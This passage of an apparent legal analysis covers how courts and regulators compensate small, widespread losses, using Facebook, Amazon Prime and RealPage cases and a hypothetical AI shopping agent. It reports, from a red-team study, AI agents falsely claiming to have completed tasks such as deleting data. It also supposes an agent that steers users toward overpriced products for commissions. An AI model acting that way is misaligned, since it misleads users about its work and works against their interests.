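A class can also shrink because some members have suffered no harm that a federal court recognises. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had flagged people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers after comparing only first and last names. A car dealer saw the alert on Sergio Ramirez's report and refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

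The Supreme Court, again by five votes to four, held that only 1,853 class members had standing to sue over the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but the class had not shown that anybody outside the company saw it. Justice Kavanaugh compared this to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. Congress had given all of them a right to sue, but the majority held that this was not enough without a concrete harm.

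The Court counted the disclosure of private information as a concrete harm, so Facebook users whose data had reached outside firms were in much the same position as the 1,853 class members. Users whose data had only been accessible to those firms were more like the 6,332. Meta's records could not be used to tell the two groups apart, but the class's lawyers did not have to try because the case settled. State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, so some claims of this kind can still proceed in state court.

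### Lloyd v Google

Judges had to decide the point in a British case. Richard Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, sued Google on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users in England and Wales. He alleged that Google had secretly tracked their web browsing for some months in 2011 and 2012 to sell advertising. English law has no general equivalent of the American class action, so Lloyd relied on an old rule that allows one person to represent others with the same interest. To keep that interest identical, he asked for a uniform sum for each user's loss of control over their data, and suggested £750, or about £3 billion in all.

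In *Lloyd v Google* (2021) the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Lloyd's claim on behalf of 4 million people. Lord Leggatt read the Data Protection Act 1998 as compensating people for financial loss or distress caused by a breach, not for the breach itself. He thought that even if people could be compensated for losing control of their data, a court would need to know how long Google had tracked each person and what it had collected, since the intrusion may have been trivial for some. Lloyd had deliberately left out these details because gathering them would have cost more than the claims were worth.

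Leggatt suggested that a representative could sue for a declaration that Google had broken the law, and that individuals could then claim for their own losses. He recognised that Lloyd had not done this because a declaration brings in no money for the investors who pay for such cases. The American users fared better mainly because Meta settled before a court had to decide how much each of them had lost.

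### Fixed sums and ruinous totals

A legislature can avoid having to measure losses by fixing damages in advance. The Video Privacy Protection Act entitles a successful claimant to at least $2,500 without proof of a specific loss. An Illinois statute on biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints, sets damages of $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim under the Illinois law over its face recognition feature, and claimants received $397 each, more than thirteen times the Cambridge Analytica average.

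The objection is that sums chosen to make one person's suit worthwhile become enormous when millions sue together. For 240 million users, $2,500 each comes to $600 billion. Meta's revenue last year was a little over $200 billion (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). A company facing such a figure may settle even a weak claim. The two objectors in the Facebook case used the statute to argue that $725 million was far too little, and Chhabria replied that they had ignored most of the risks of losing. The Ninth Circuit accepts that constitutional due process limits the total in extreme cases.

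Total damages also depend on what counts as one violation. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the restaurant chain White Castle broke the biometric law each time it scanned a worker's fingerprint without proper consent. The company estimated that its 9,500 workers could claim more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to a single award. The federal consumer credit statute sets a stricter limit, capping a class's fixed damages at $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. That protects lenders from ruin, but $1 million hardly deters a large lender. Illinois's limit of one award per person seems better, provided the award is modest.

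### New Mexico's $25 billion penalty

A state can sue without a class. New Mexico's attorney general sued in 2021 under the state's Unfair Practices Act, which allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. On 25 September 2026, after a two-week trial in Santa Fe, jurors found that Meta had lied wilfully on 26 occasions, as Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports. The statements concerned privacy, hate speech, misinformation and Facebook's review of outside app developers after the scandal. The jurors rejected the state's claims about three other statements. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, notes that the state failed to prove that Facebook had made false claims about removing harmful content, such as misinformation about Covid-19.

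Judge Francis Mathew found that Facebook had promised to tell people when apps misused their data but notified the users of only two apps out of thousands. Facebook employees had warned that the company could not keep its promises.

The jury counted violations by multiplying each statement by the number of people in New Mexico who might have seen it. That produced about 43.9 million violations in a state of 2.1 million people, more than 18 million of them over Facebook's response to Cambridge Analytica (Hendricks 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*). At $5,000 per violation, the maximum penalty was $219.5 billion. On 21 October Mathew ruled that the law would justify that amount but cut it to $25 billion, about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion and Meta for no more than $3.45 billion (Hendricks 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

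The different routes have produced very different sums from the same scandal:

| Who acted | Amount | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission, 2019 | $5 billion | US Treasury |
| Users' class action, settled 2022 | $725 million | Lawyers and about 17 million users |
| 46 states and two territories, 2026 | $459 million | The states and territories |
| New Mexico, 2026 | $25 billion, which Meta says it will appeal | School building and other state projects |

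The penalty may well be reduced. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports the view of Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, that the penalty's weakest point is counting people without proof that they saw a statement or relied on it. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University objected to counting the same person more than once. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law thought that size alone would not overturn the penalty, because the statute allows one for each wilful violation. Meta also argues that the penalty violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines and is a tax on speech. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take three or four years, while interest adds 15% a year.

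Goldman's objection seems right, since a person who saw ten similar promises did not suffer ten separate harms. But even the $3.45 billion that Meta suggested is nearly five times what it paid to settle with the whole national class, and New Mexico has under 1% of the country's Facebook users. The state could ask for so much because it did not have to prove anyone's losses.

New Mexico's users will get none of this money. Torrez said they can still bring their own claims. However, those who stayed in the class action gave up any claims based on the same facts. New Mexico was the only state to take the privacy claims to trial.

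### What users of an AI agent would have to show

If the 10 million people whom the shopping agent steered into paying $6 too much sued as a class, their lawyers would have to overcome the agent's terms of service, which might require arbitration. They would also need a claim that the economic loss rule doesn't bar, such as breach of contract, misrepresentation or violation of a consumer protection statute.

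They would have a stronger case for standing than the Facebook users, because $6 is a concrete loss. The difficulty would be the users who had not overpaid, perhaps because the agent happened to pick the cheapest kettle. Federal courts disagree about how many such people a class may include. The Supreme Court took up a case on this question in 2025 but dismissed it without deciding the question.

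Common questions would be most likely to outweigh individual ones if a single cause had affected everyone, such as a rule that ranked sellers by the commission they paid, or a false promise to every user that the agent finds the lowest price. Renters who sued over pricing software similarly pointed to a single program behind many rents. A class would be much harder to certify if the agent had bargained differently for each user, as the agents did in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, because the firm would argue that every negotiation needed its own trial.

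Users whom an agent had persuaded of something false would have the weakest case. Causation and loss would be as hard to prove as in an individual suit, and each conversation would differ. If a statute set a fixed sum in damages, users would not have to prove the amount of their loss, but after *TransUnion* they would still need a concrete injury to sue in federal court. A state attorney general in New Mexico's position could sue without showing such an injury, provided the firm had made false statements to the public.

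Even a successful class action over the kettles could overpay a few users and leave most with nothing. Suppose the firm settled for $12 million, a fifth of the harm, and the lawyers took 25%. If the administrator approved claims from 7% of users, as in the Facebook case, 700,000 people would share $9 million, before administrative costs. They would get nearly $13 each for a $6 loss, and the other 9.3 million would get nothing. A court could avoid this by insisting on automatic refunds based on the firm's records instead of claim forms.

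## The FTC's Amazon Prime refunds

Amazon Prime is a subscription that gives shoppers faster delivery, films and other benefits for $14.99 a month or $139 a year. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people without their consent and made it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Few subscribers would have gone to court over a few months' fees, but the FTC could sue without them, and many got refunds without filing a claim.

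### The sign-up and cancellation screens

Shoppers without Prime saw a page offering it before they could pay for an order. In a version from May 2018, an orange button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" and a blue link beside it read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". Anyone who clicked the button joined Prime at once, even if they never completed the order. The price and the automatic renewal appeared in small print underneath.

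The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2024) sets out the FTC's allegations that cancelling Prime took longer than signing up. Subscribers allegedly had to find the right link and then complete a "four-page, six-click, fifteen-option" process. The process reminded them of the benefits they had used, suggested an annual plan and put the button that ended the membership at the bottom of the last page. Amazon's internal name for the process was Iliad, the title of Homer's epic about the Trojan War.

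The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that Amazon executives knew people were joining Prime by accident and rejected fixes that would reduce subscriptions. It also alleged that in 2020 Amazon made the American sign-up page clearer, lost subscribers and reversed the changes. Amazon replied that only a small number of people had joined unintentionally and offered expert evidence that shoppers understood the screens.

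### The statute and the settlement

The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, known as ROSCA. The act covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to be charged, as when a subscription renews until the customer cancels. The seller must clearly disclose all the important terms before collecting payment details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

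Amazon argued that customers accepted Prime once, by clicking, so their silence played no part. Judge John Chun rejected this argument five days before the trial (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order*, 2025). He also ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting payment details before showing Prime's terms, and that two executives would be personally liable for any violations by the company. He left the jury to decide whether the terms were clear, whether customers had consented and whether cancelling was simple. The two sides settled on the fourth day of trial, before the jury decided these questions (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025).

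The district court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025) required Amazon to pay the government a $1 billion civil penalty and put $1.5 billion into a refund fund. Amazon also had to give shoppers a clear way to decline Prime, show the price and renewal terms on every sign-up page, and let people cancel as easily as they had joined. The FTC estimated that 35 million people were affected. Amazon did not admit the allegations and said it had "always followed the law" (AARP's *Millions of Customers Will Soon Receive up to $200*).

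### How the refunds have gone

It was impractical to ask 35 million people whether they had meant to join Prime, so the settlement relied on Amazon's records of what they did afterwards. People who joined through one of the disputed screens between June 2019 and June 2025, and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period, automatically got their fees back, up to $51. People who used up to ten could file a claim, as could those who tried and failed to cancel. This is a rough test of consent, because anyone who joins by accident and keeps shopping on Amazon will soon use some benefits.

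Amazon sent the first payments in November 2025 and was due to finish that round by 24 December, according to Axios' *Amazon is sending out Amazon Prime FTC settlement refunds. What to know* (2025). By September 2026 it had issued more than $845 million, the FTC reports on its refund page. At no more than $51 each, the refunds went to at least 16 million people, or nearly half of the estimated 35 million, though some may not have cashed them within the 60 days before they expire. The Facebook settlement paid only about 7% of eligible people, mainly because they had to file claims.

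Under the original order, eligibility would widen until Amazon had paid out at least $1 billion, as Fortune's *Amazon Prime settlement* (2025) explained, and any money left at the end would return to the company. On 17 September the FTC (2026) announced a revised order. It covers people who used up to 20 benefits a year, makes all remaining payments automatic and raises the maximum refund from $51 to $200. But according to Lake, in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers*, people will get the extra $149 only if they have already accepted a refund and the total that customers accept has not reached a threshold by February 2027. Payments run until April 2027.

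The FTC was too generous in describing the settlement as full relief. The original $51 covered less than four months of Prime, so someone who had unknowingly paid $139 for a year got back just over a third of it. But Amazon pays the costs of distribution on top of the fund, and no lawyers take a quarter of it. The first refunds arrived about 29 months after the FTC sued, and the FTC dated the unlawful sign-ups back to 2014.

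### How small losses become a substantial injury

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and concerns something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the firm intended to mislead anyone. It also does not have to prove that a particular customer relied on the statement and lost money, as Moffatt had to do against Air Canada.

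A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC said in a 1980 policy statement that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. A federal appeals court accepted this in *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988) and held that Orkin, a pest control company, had caused substantial injury. Orkin had promised customers a fixed annual fee for as long as they owned their homes, then raised the fee for about 207,000 of them. Over four years it collected more than $7 million that it was not entitled to, or about $8 a year from each customer.

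The FTC can add everyone's losses together when deciding whether they are substantial, whereas tort law measures the loss of each person who sues. The economic loss rule does not apply because the FTC is enforcing a statute, not a duty of care. In the shopping agent example, the total injury would be $60 million, more than eight times what Orkin collected.

The other two parts of the unfairness test would be harder to satisfy. Users could avoid the overcharge by checking prices elsewhere, though the firm markets the agent as saving them that work and does not tell them how it ranks products. The firm would also argue that commissions from sellers pay for a free service. Some users might think $6 a year is a fair price, but they can't make that choice without knowing about the commissions. The FTC would have a simpler case if the firm had advertised that its agent finds the lowest price, because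 that claim would be deceptive. Selling an agent that merely bargains badly, like the weaker models in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, would probably be neither unfair nor deceptive unless the supplier had promised something better.

Agents can also make false statements of their own. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents fail in a laboratory. In several cases an agent falsely reported that it had completed a task, for example claiming to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. In the same way, a shopping agent could report that it had cancelled a subscription while the charges continued. If this happened often, the firm could be liable for deception even if it had not intended any, although the FTC would be unlikely to act on a single error.

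The FTC's powers are much less suited to addressing changed beliefs than financial loss. Its 1980 statement ordinarily excludes emotional and other subjective harm. An agent that persuades people to buy a useless supplement causes them financial loss, but one that changes their view of an election probably does not injure them as the FTC defines injury. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, so if the FTC decides not to bring a case, they have to rely on state law.

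### When the FTC can collect money

The FTC can usually get an order to stop an unfair practice, but getting refunds has been harder since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's companies had made short-term loans whose prominent terms suggested a single repayment, while the fine print allowed the companies to renew the loan automatically and charge again. Between 2008 and 2012 they collected more than $1.3 billion in deceptive charges. A trial judge ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion under a section of the FTC Act that authorizes permanent injunctions. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the order. Justice Breyer reasoned that an injunction is aimed at future conduct, and that Congress had provided for refunds elsewhere in the Act, under conditions the FTC had bypassed.

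The FTC had used the shortcut for decades. To win refunds without it, the agency must either show that a firm broke a specific rule on unfair or deceptive practices, or win an order in its own administrative proceedings and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Refund claims also generally have a three-year limit. A firm usually pays no civil penalty for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless it knowingly broke a rule or knew that the FTC had already condemned the same practice in an earlier case. The FTC obtained a $5 billion civil penalty from Facebook in 2019 because the company had allegedly violated an existing order.

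Amazon was under no such order over Prime. The FTC could seek both refunds and penalties because Congress made a violation of ROSCA count as a violation of an FTC rule. In 2023 the maximum penalty was $50,120 per violation, and Chun held that a new violation occurs each time a company unlawfully charges a customer. The agreed penalty of $1 billion is about $29 for each of the 35 million people affected.

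Suppose the shopping agent enrolled its 10 million users in a $6 subscription without their consent. ROSCA would apply, and the theoretical maximum penalty would be about $501 billion. If the agent instead took $6 from each user by ranking expensive kettles first, no comparable rule would clearly apply. The firm would probably have to stop, but it could keep what it had earned unless the FTC used the slower procedure and proved something close to fraud.

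Penalties also depend on what the firm knew or should have known. The FTC could cite Amazon's own documents, one of which called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". An agent trained to maximise sales might learn to steer users without anyone at the firm discussing it, and the FTC would then have to argue that the firm should have known.

The FTC can write new rules, but the process is slow and courts can overturn the result. In October 2024 it adopted a rule requiring sellers to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up, which would have extended beyond online sales. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. The FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, which the law requires when a rule will affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. ROSCA still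 applied, so the Amazon case went ahead.

### Cases about AI products

Most of the AI cases that the FTC announced or completed in 2025 were about sellers' exaggerated claims. DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The software company accessiBe paid $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to people with disabilities. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was only 53% accurate on general writing. The settlement required Workado to stop making unsupported claims and to notify customers, but the company paid nothing. In August 2025 the FTC also sued Air AI, alleging that it had misled small businesses about how much they could earn with its software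 that makes sales calls.

These cases show that deception law applies to AI without amendment. They are less helpful to a user whose agent quietly serves someone else's interests, because in them the FTC could compare each company's advertising with what its product did.

The FTC has been more cautious about what AI tools produce. In 2024 it issued an order barring Rytr, a writing assistant, from offering a service that generated customer reviews, some of which contained details the user had never supplied. It cancelled the order in December 2025 after concluding that the complaint did not show a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. In September 2025 it began a study of companion chatbots, ordering seven companies to provide information that included how they test for harm to children. Such a study can lead to a lawsuit but does not itself provide compensation.

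Since May 2026, the FTC has also been able to enforce the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. As with ROSCA, a violation counts as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek penalties for a first violation.

### Taking the profit when nobody can measure the loss

A refund requires an estimate of what each person lost. Disgorgement makes the wrongdoer give up its profit from the wrong, whatever the victims lost. It is based on unjust enrichment, the principle that people should not keep gains they had no right to make. This principle has long applied to disloyal human agents, such as a buyer who takes a secret commission.

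The US Supreme Court used the principle in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the agency without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, and the Court accepted that the damage from such a publication was generally impossible to measure. Snepp had to hand over his earnings from the book. In 2020 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to Facebook, which had allegedly tracked users' browsing after they logged out. It held that under California law users could claim the profits made from their data even if they had lost no money. Facebook later settled for $90 million.

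Disgorgement could therefore be used in some cases where an AI agent distorts people's beliefs. If a drug company paid a chatbot's developer $5 million to have it recommend a treatment, nobody could put a price on each user's changed opinion, but the payment would be easy to find. Disgorgement would not help where a developer carelessly misinformed people and earned nothing extra from it. It is also hard to apply when lawful and unlawful income are mixed. For example, Prime brought in $25 billion a year in fees, according to the FTC, and most subscribers presumably wanted it.

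In the kettle example, suppose sellers paid the firm $1 in commission out of every $6 that users overpaid. Disgorgement would take $10 million from the firm, though users had lost $60 million. Disgorgement alone would remove the incentive to steer users only if the firm were certain to be caught, so a court or regulator would still need to add a penalty.

After *AMG*, the FTC can no longer use its injunction power to obtain monetary disgorgement, but it can still seek an order to destroy what a company built through a violation. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models and algorithms that it had allegedly developed from customers' pictures without proper consent. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. It could deprive a shopping firm of an agent trained on data it had obtained deceptively, and the cost of retraining might matter more to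 the firm than a modest fine. However, users would not get their $6 back.

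## RealPage and the renters' price-fixing settlements

RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas, sells landlords software that recommends what to charge for each apartment. Millions of Americans have rented homes priced this way, and few had heard of the company. In October 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software used competing landlords' private data, and renters began suing within days. Four years later a federal judge approved settlements that will pay them $359.9 million.

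Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from a lawsuit that the US government and a group of states filed in August 2024 and later extended to six large landlords. The Department of Justice (2025) quotes the companies' internal documents at length in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*. RealPage denies wrongdoing, and the allegations have not gone to trial.

### From private leases to a recommended rent

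Apartment listings show asking rents, but not what tenants paid after discounts, what existing tenants pay when they renew, or how many leases are about to end. The government alleges that landlords who used RealPage's two main programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), gave RealPage all of this information every night. About 3 million apartments were in buildings that used the two programs, and data from RealPage's other products brought the total to more than 16 million.

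AIRM turned the data into rents in three stages. RealPage first trained statistical models on millions of leases and applications to predict how many people would apply or renew. It used the same trained models for landlords across the country.

Each night the software then compared, say, a building's one-bedroom apartments with similar ones nearby. It worked out the lowest and highest rents that competitors were actually getting, estimated how many tenants the landlord would lose at each price, and recommended a rent for all the one-bedroom apartments.

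After the landlord had set that rent, the software adjusted it for each apartment based on factors such as the view, how long the apartment had been empty and when the new lease would end. To avoid too many leases ending at once, it set higher rents for those that would end at a busy time. Any landlord could also let it adjust for competitors' expected vacancies, and this adjustment only ever raised the price.

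Several rules pushed the recommendations upwards. Suppose competitors' rents for similar apartments run from $1,400 to $1,700, and a landlord with many empty apartments charges $1,420. Acting alone, the landlord might cut the rent to $1,350 to fill them, but AIRM would not recommend less than $1,400. If no rent above that floor would fill the building, AIRM lowered the number of apartments it aimed to let and recommended the rent that earned the most from the smaller number. Once a building had reached its target, AIRM could recommend the competitors' top rent of $1,700, even if the landlord had been charging far less.

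Landlords could refuse a recommendation, but RealPage made refusing harder than accepting. A property manager could accept every recommendation at once but had to write a business reason for each refusal. A RealPage adviser who disagreed with the reason could take the matter to the manager's boss. Landlords could also let the software apply its recommendations automatically, within limits.

Between 2017 and mid-2023, landlords set rents within 1% of the software's recommendation in 40% to 50% of cases, and within 5% in more than 85%. The government relies on the higher figure, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because 5% of a $1,600 rent is $80, more than economists think the software added to the average rent.

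### What renters lost

Tenants had almost no way of noticing the overcharge. Levine (2026) points out in *Rented an Apartment Since 2018?* that the names of RealPage's programs almost never appeared on a lease or receipt. Comparing prices didn't help much, because the building next door might use the same software. Part of the loss came from discounts that tenants were never offered. RealPage advised landlords to stop giving new tenants a free month or waiving fees, and the share of apartments with such offers fell from about 30% in 2013 to under 15% in 2023.

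The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied buildings that adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019. These buildings raised rents more than others in good times and cut them more in bad times, which suggests that the software helped landlords respond to demand. But where more landlords used it, rents were higher, even in buildings without it. The data fit joint pricing by landlords better than independent pricing, and the economists estimated that joint pricing raised rents by about $25 a month per apartment.

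In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms cost tenants in buildings that used them an average of $70 a month, and a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. Both estimates depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination, so both are uncertain.

RealPage's lawyer told reporters that the company's use of private data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies (Fortune, 2025). The company also says that fewer than 10% of American rental homes use its software (Fortune, *America's landlords settle claim they used rent-setting algorithms to gouge consumers nationwide*, 2025).

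Calder-Wang and Kim's finding of price cuts in bad times gives the first claim some support. But RealPage advertised that its software would help landlords outperform the market by 2% to 7%. When a landlord complained in 2023 that rents were not falling despite many empty apartments, RealPage explained that the model projected more revenue from leasing "fewer units at higher prices". That is hard to reconcile with fewer vacancies. The national share also matters less than the share in each neighbourhood, because tenants choose among nearby buildings.

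### The renters' class action

The federal courts combined the renters' lawsuits before Judge Waverly Crenshaw in Nashville. As Freshfields' *Key Development in the Algorithmic Collusion Saga* (2025) explains, the renters alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with RealPage as the hub and its agreements with the landlords as the spokes. In such cases, it is hard to prove that the landlords also had an understanding with one another.

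In December 2023 Judge Crenshaw let the main case proceed but declined to treat the arrangement as ordinary price fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. The renters would have to prove that it harmed competition and that any benefits did not outweigh the harm. This made the case slower and riskier, and probably lowered the amount the landlords were willing to pay to settle.

In October 2025 the first 26 settlements brought in $141.8 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the country's largest landlord. In May 2026 another 11 landlords agreed to pay $218 million. The Real Deal's *RealPage rent-fixing settlements pass $200M (and counting)* (2026) lists $56 million from Equity Residential and $53 million each from Camden and Mid-America. Greystar paid about $53 for each of the more than 946,000 apartments it manages, while Mid-America paid about $530 for each of its roughly 100,000.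 One reason for the gap may be that Greystar mostly manages buildings for other owners, who collect the rent.

On 15 October 2026, Crenshaw gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, totaling $359,925,000, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Robins Kaplan, one of the law firms representing the renters. The landlords admitted nothing. They agreed to stop giving RealPage private data for pricing competitors' apartments and to cooperate in the case against the remaining defendants, including RealPage.

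Renters can claim until 29 January 2027 if, between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025, they paid rent directly to the landlord of a building licensed to use RealPage's pricing software. They need documents showing that they paid rent there, and will receive a share in proportion to the rent they paid. Those who do nothing get no money and can no longer sue the landlords that settled, though they could still share in later settlements, according to the official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

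### What each renter may receive

News reports put the class in the millions without giving a figure, so any estimate of the payments needs assumptions. In 2023 a RealPage salesperson said that landlords used its software to price about 4.8 million apartments. If that number held for all 85 months and three households lived in each apartment in turn, the class would contain 14.4 million households, each of which stayed for about 28 months. If lawyers' fees and other costs took a third of the fund, $240 million would remain.

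If every household filed a claim, the average payment would be about $17. If only 7% did, as in the Facebook settlement, about a million households would receive $238 each and more than 13 million would receive nothing. Larger payments may attract more claims than Facebook's $29 did, but many people will no longer have a lease or bank records from 2019.

A household that stayed for 28 months lost $700 at $25 a month, or nearly $2,000 at $70 a month, so a payment of $238 would return between an eighth and a third of the loss. The whole fund is less than a tenth of what the White House economists thought renters had lost in 2023 alone, although the remaining defendants may still add to it.

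### The Justice Department's settlement

In November 2025 RealPage agreed to change its software under the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). When the software calculates a rent, it may no longer use the private data of competing landlords, with narrow exceptions. RealPage can still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. The software must let rents go as far below the competitors' range as it lets them go above it. It may not lower the number of apartments it aims to lease, or recommend a competitor's top rent because a building is full. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations.

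A monitor will check compliance for at least three years at RealPage's expense. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

Renters get no money from this settlement. In civil antitrust cases, the federal government generally seeks orders about future conduct and can claim damages only for its own losses as a buyer. The settlement also doesn't help renters prove their claims. If the government had won at trial, renters could have used the judgment as evidence that RealPage broke the law, but they can't use a settlement reached before any testimony that way.

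The court approved the deal in May 2026. MLex described the approval as final in its headline, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), but as preliminary in the summary below it. Final approval is more likely, because federal law provides for a single decision after a period of public comment. The distinction makes little practical difference, because RealPage had agreed to follow the terms while it waited for the court.

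### The states' settlements with landlords

Nine states settled with Greystar for $7 million in November 2025, and nine agreed to a $7 million settlement with another landlord, LivCor, in June 2026. Greystar also had to stop using algorithms that rely on competitors' private data (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison announces $7 million settlement with nation's largest landlord*, 2025).

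The Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Plaintiff States' Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026) lets the states spend the money from LivCor on antitrust enforcement, including economists and training for their lawyers. It leaves renters free to bring their own claims, but LivCor is not among the landlords that paid into the renters' fund.

| Route | Money | Who gets it | Time taken |
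|---|---|---|---|
| Renters' class action against landlords | $359.9 million | Renters who claim, after fees | 4 years from the first suit to final approval |
| Justice Department against RealPage | None | Nobody | 15 months from suit to settlement |
| Nine states against Greystar and LivCor | $14 million | State governments | 10 and 17 months from suit to settlement |

The class action and the states also came into conflict. Law360's *IN RE* reports that in October 2025 four attorneys general called the first class settlements "weak". The states had a stake in the settlements because the landlords argued that they would also release claims that states might bring on their residents' behalf. The renters' lawyers took the same position in June 2026 against four states and the District of Columbia. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that Crenshaw's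 order approved the releases along with the amounts. If the releases cover the states' damages claims, people in those places have given up a second chance of compensation, mostly without knowing it.

### Why antitrust law compensates lost money

A negligence claim by the renters would probably have failed under the economic loss rule, because they lost only money. Antitrust law avoids the rule because a statute creates the claim, so judges do not have to decide whether the landlord owed a duty of care. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets anyone injured in their "business or property" by an antitrust violation sue for three times the loss, plus lawyers' fees. In *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a consumer who pays too much because of price fixing is injured in their property.

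Antitrust law also has its own way of preventing the unlimited liability that worried Cardozo and Cuéllar. Since *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), generally only people who bought directly from a member of the conspiracy can claim damages under federal law, so the class consists of people who paid rent directly to the landlord. The limit is clear, but it leaves out some victims if Calder-Wang and Kim are right that tenants in buildings without the software also paid more. Those tenants get nothing from the fund.

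Tripling the damages makes a suit worthwhile only when renters sue together. A renter suing alone over a $700 loss could win $2,100, but hiring economists to prove the overcharge would cost far more. An overcharge of $25 a month on 4.8 million apartments over 85 months would total about $10 billion, or $30 billion after tripling. Each member of a price-fixing conspiracy is liable for the whole amount, minus what others have already paid, and cannot make the others contribute. A landlord that refuses to settle therefore risks paying for everyone. Even so, the renters accepted about 3.5% of that $10 billion from the landlords that settled, which suggests that their lawyers saw a serious risk of losing.

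Renters also did not each have to show what their own landlord would otherwise have charged. An economist can compare rents across buildings and years, adjust for location and demand, and estimate the average overcharge for the whole class. The Supreme Court accepted in *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946) that a reasonable estimate is enough once a claimant has proved the violation, because the wrongdoer created the uncertainty. The landlords could have argued that an average hides tenants who bargained or paid less in a downturn. Crenshaw did not have to decide this because he certified the class only for settlement.

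### The shared data and the common intermediary

The law against price fixing requires an agreement. Landlords who each decide on their own to raise the rent are not breaking it, even if they all do so in the same week. Two facts in the renters' case pointed to an agreement. The landlords gave their private data to the same company, RealPage, and they knew that it would use the data to price their competitors' apartments. A Greystar manager testified to understanding that the landlords' data went into a single pool. A potential client wrote to RealPage that using other subscribers' data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing".

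RealPage also brought the landlords together. At an online meeting in May 2021, representatives of 15 landlords typed their plans for rent increases and discounts into the chat over about 15 minutes. One of them asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?" Competitors rarely leave such a record, and a claim against landlords who had only bought the same program would have been much weaker.

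The Justice Department's settlement likewise lets RealPage keep selling software that sets rents from a landlord's own records and public listings, even if rents rise as a result. Programs that raise prices without any shared data are therefore largely outside this kind of case.

The firm whose shopping agent steers users to expensive kettles would not be liable for price-fixing if it acted alone. But if rival kettle sellers gave the firm their private prices and let its software set what each of them charged, buyers would have a claim much like the renters'. Damages would be tripled, so a $6 overcharge would become $18 for each buyer, or $180 million for 10 million buyers. Users whom an agent had misled about politics would have no such claim, because a changed opinion is not an injury to business or property.

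## Pricing programs that raise prices without an agreement

Renters could show that their landlords had shared private data through RealPage. Guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued over similar software in 2023 without alleging that the hotels had pooled any data, and they lost.

### The Las Vegas hotels

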